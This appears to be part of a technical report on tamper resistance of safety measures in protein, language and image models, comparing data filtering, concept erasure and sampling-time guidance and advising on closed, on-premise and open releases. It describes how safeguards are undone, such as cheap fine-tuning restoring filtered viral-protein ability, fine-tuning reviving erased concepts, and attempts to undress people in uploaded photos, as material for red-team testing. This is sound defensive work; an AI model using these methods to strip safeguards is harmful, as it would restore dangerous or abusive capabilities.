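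A developer can't certify a model as tamper-resistant by showing that it lacks certain information, or by reporting how long one attack took. Tamper resistance depends on how much effort the easiest attack anyone can find requires, and testers can only establish an upper limit on that effort.

### The price of recovery

The best evidence on that loss comes from protein models, which predict missing parts of a protein's sequence and can help researchers estimate the effects of mutations. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. At the largest size, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124, while results for other proteins barely changed.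 Larger models lost more because the unfiltered ones got better at viral proteins as they grew, while the filtered ones mostly didn't.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. It used between 0.25% and 0.4% of the computation needed to train the model, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The smallest models had recovered by the researchers' first check.

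Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* at under $100 as well. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps isn't much, and that someone able to run 100 can probably run thousands. They expect the data to be harder to obtain, since creating WMDP's texts and questions cost over $200,000. This is plausible for specialised weapons knowledge, but not for viral proteins, whose sequences are in public databases, or for nudity, since pictures for retraining an image model are easy to find. A developer should therefore estimate the cost of data separately from the cost of computing.

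### Current practice and the EU ban

Closed services rely mainly on checks around the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Images 2.5. Chen and colleagues note that the company has also described removing unsafe pictures from the training data of its earlier DALL·E 3. Filtering training data was already common for language models by 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found no leading developer that gave precise details of what it removed or how it tested the result.

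Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open-weight image model, by running a classifier over the images and training on what was left. When Chen and colleagues compared it with version 1.4 on their four sets of prompts, it produced only 2% fewer unsafe images overall. Nudity fell by 12% on I2P but rose by 16% on the prompts they had made from a template. The two versions also have different text encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. Even so, filtering did far less here than in *Deep Ignorance*. The filter aimed mostly at sexual images, which explains the weak results on violence and horror. An image model may still be able to produce nudity by combining what it learns from swimwear, medical pictures and classical paintings.

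Developers who serve users in the European Union must also comply with a ban on offering nudification apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into nude ones. The ban has applied since December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment to the AI Act that introduced the ban also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

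Users may try to use a general image editor as a nudification app, even though it isn't sold as one. A provider should test whether this works and get legal advice on how far the ban on such apps extends to general tools. Tests like I2P don't cover this because they use only text prompts. The provider's test has to include requests to edit photos of clothed people, using either people who have consented or artificial faces.

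### When erasure repays its time

Erasure takes time once, while SLD adds time to every image. If erasure takes T seconds and SLD adds d seconds per image, their total times are equal after T/d images. Wei and colleagues measured about 750 seconds for removing unsafe content with ESD and 2.5 seconds for generating an ordinary image. SLD's third prediction adds at most half of that 2.5 seconds, or 1.25 seconds, so it would take at least 750/1.25 = 600 images for SLD to use as much time as erasure.

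Other measurements give very different answers.

| Source of the times | Erasure method | Erasure time | SLD's extra time per image | Images until erasure pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ESD-u | 397 s | 1.0 s | about 400 |
| Wei and colleagues, with the estimate for SLD | ESD | 750 s | 1.25 s | 600 |
| Chen and colleagues | AdvUnlearn | 36,276 s | 1.0 s | about 36,000 |

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) lists 535 seconds for erasing ten concepts with MACE and 0.5 extra seconds per image for SLD, so SLD's added time would equal MACE's erasure time after 1,070 images. *CGCE* (2025) reports about 4,500 seconds for ESD and only 0.08 extra seconds per image for SLD, which raises that number to about 56,000 images. Such a small delay is hard to explain when SLD makes a third prediction at every step, unless the program ran the predictions in parallel on hardware with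 spare capacity. Farashah and colleagues needed only about five seconds to train TEA, and SLD's extra time would exceed that after four images.

The costs are small. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin et al., 2026) assumes that a suitable processor costs $4 an hour. At that price, 750 seconds of erasure costs 83 cents and AdvUnlearn's ten hours cost $40, while SLD's extra 1.25 seconds per image would add about $1,400 per million images. The paper also measured three other sampling-time methods on SDXL-Turbo, a fast image model. These added 14% to 126% to the time per image, or $110 to $960 per million images.

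A busy service passes any of these break-even points quickly, so time is seldom a good reason to choose guidance. Time alone doesn't justify erasure either, because the calculation assumes that both methods remove the same content and do the same damage, which is rarely true. It also leaves out the staff time spent checking an edited model for lost abilities, which will usually cost far more than the edit.

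### A closed image service

When a company offers an image generator and photo editor through its own website, users can't access the code or weights, so they can't train the model further to recover removed concepts unless the company sells fine-tuning. The company should start with a screen for requests and a classifier for finished images, since neither changes the pictures it lets through. It can then use SLD only to retry a request after the classifier has blocked an image.

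This limits how much time guidance adds and how much it damages harmless pictures. If 1% of images need a retry, SLD's extra 1.25 seconds averages 0.0125 seconds per image, so a 750-second erasure would save time only after 60,000 images. Erasure becomes worthwhile if the classifier blocks so many images that retries slow the service, or if some unsafe pictures keep getting past it. An edited text encoder would be a sensible choice, because it resists adversarial prompts well and users of a closed service can't replace it.

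The company should test the complete system before release, with every safeguard switched on and the same settings that users will get. The tests should include:

- direct and indirect requests for each kind of forbidden content, in each language the service supports
- adversarial prompts written against this particular system, with several attempts per prompt
- edits of uploaded photos, including attempts to undress the person shown
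- harmless requests close to the forbidden ones, such as swimwear, surgery and war photography

People should look at a sample of the results, because the detector that guards the service can't reveal its own mistakes.

After release, a sudden rise in blocked images usually means someone is attacking the service or an update has changed the generator. Appeals that concentrate on one harmless subject suggest a threshold or training problem. A confirmed unsafe image that received a low score is more serious, because lowering the threshold slightly won't catch the next one. In that case, the company should add a second detector or edit the model. It should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the sampler. For example, SLD's default setting could have no effect after a switch to a fast eight-step model.

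A closed language service can go further by limiting knowledge of a subject to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the subject out of the training data and then giving trusted users, such as approved researchers, a database on it. The filtered model can still use that material when it appears in the prompt. This is a weakness in an open release, but in a closed service it lets the model draw on the database.

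### A model on a business customer's servers

Suppose a developer supplies an image model to an advertising agency that runs it on its own servers. The agency could remove any safeguard, but it has a contract to honor and a reputation to protect, so accidents are the larger risk. An employee might load the wrong text encoder or leave out the output classifier while updating the software, and the agency will probably fine-tune the model on its clients' products.

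The developer should therefore erase the forbidden content and deliver the edited parts as one package, with the output classifier switched on. The contract should require the agency to keep the classifier and to retest the model after every change. The choice of erasure method should depend on which erasures survive fine-tuning. ESD looks risky, since harmless fine-tuning brought back nearly all the celebrities and objects it had removed. UCE held up much better on those targets but left too much unsafe content even before fine-tuning, so nudity and violence need another edit or a stricter classifier. Hardening takes only six minutes, so it is worth trying as long as the developer measures the result.

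Before delivery, the developer should fine-tune copies of the model on sets of perhaps 50, 200 and 500 pictures like the agency's. After each round, it should rerun the original safety tests and try many harmless prompts, in case erased content appears without being requested. The agency can run a shorter version of this test on its own models.

The clearest warning is that the classifier starts blocking more images for ordinary requests. This probably means that fine-tuning has revived an erased concept, and the agency should go back to the previous version until the developer has erased the concept again. If the agency keeps asking to turn the classifier off, the developer should find out which harmless images the classifier is blocking. For content where even one failure would be unacceptable, the developer should keep the model on its own servers and offer fine-tuning there, so that it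 can test each new version before anyone uses it.

### An open release

Once the weights are public, the developer can't correct a mistake in copies that people already have. Xiahou and colleagues assume that a provider isn't responsible for what others do by modifying the weights. This assumption makes erasure methods easier to compare, but it leaves out weight modification, the attack that matters most for dangerous capabilities.

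The developer has to filter the training data first because they can't do it later. For a language model, they should remove the dangerous material from all stages of training and could add suppression during training, as in DETER. Circuit breaking may help against people who paste the missing information into a prompt. For an image model, filtering should cover every forbidden theme, and a weight edit can then weaken any forbidden content the model still draws. The developer should also include an output classifier to protect users who don't want unsafe pictures.

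The tests should try to undo these safeguards. They should fine-tune the model on the forbidden subject and on harmless data, with several optimisers and learning rates, and with the attention weights rescaled as Rosati and colleagues did. For language models, they should also combine fine-tuning with supplying passages that contain the answers. The developer should report how many tokens or images, how much computing and how much effort to get the data the easiest successful attack required. The developer should also run the same attacks on the unfiltered model, or one of similar ability, because otherwise nobody can tell how much the filter contributed.

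Before testing, the developer should decide what cost of restoring a dangerous ability would be too low. If testers can restore one for $80 with public data, the developer should treat the filtered model as if it had that ability. If that would make an open release unacceptable, the developer should offer the model as a closed service instead. The developer has less reason to withhold the weights if another open model already has the same ability, because attackers would use that one.

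After a release, the developer should watch for altered versions on model-sharing sites and for new research that makes recovery easier. It can ask the sites to remove altered versions, but copies will remain. An easier attack is mainly a reason to repeat the tests before publishing the next model, which will probably be more capable and so more dangerous if the filter fails.
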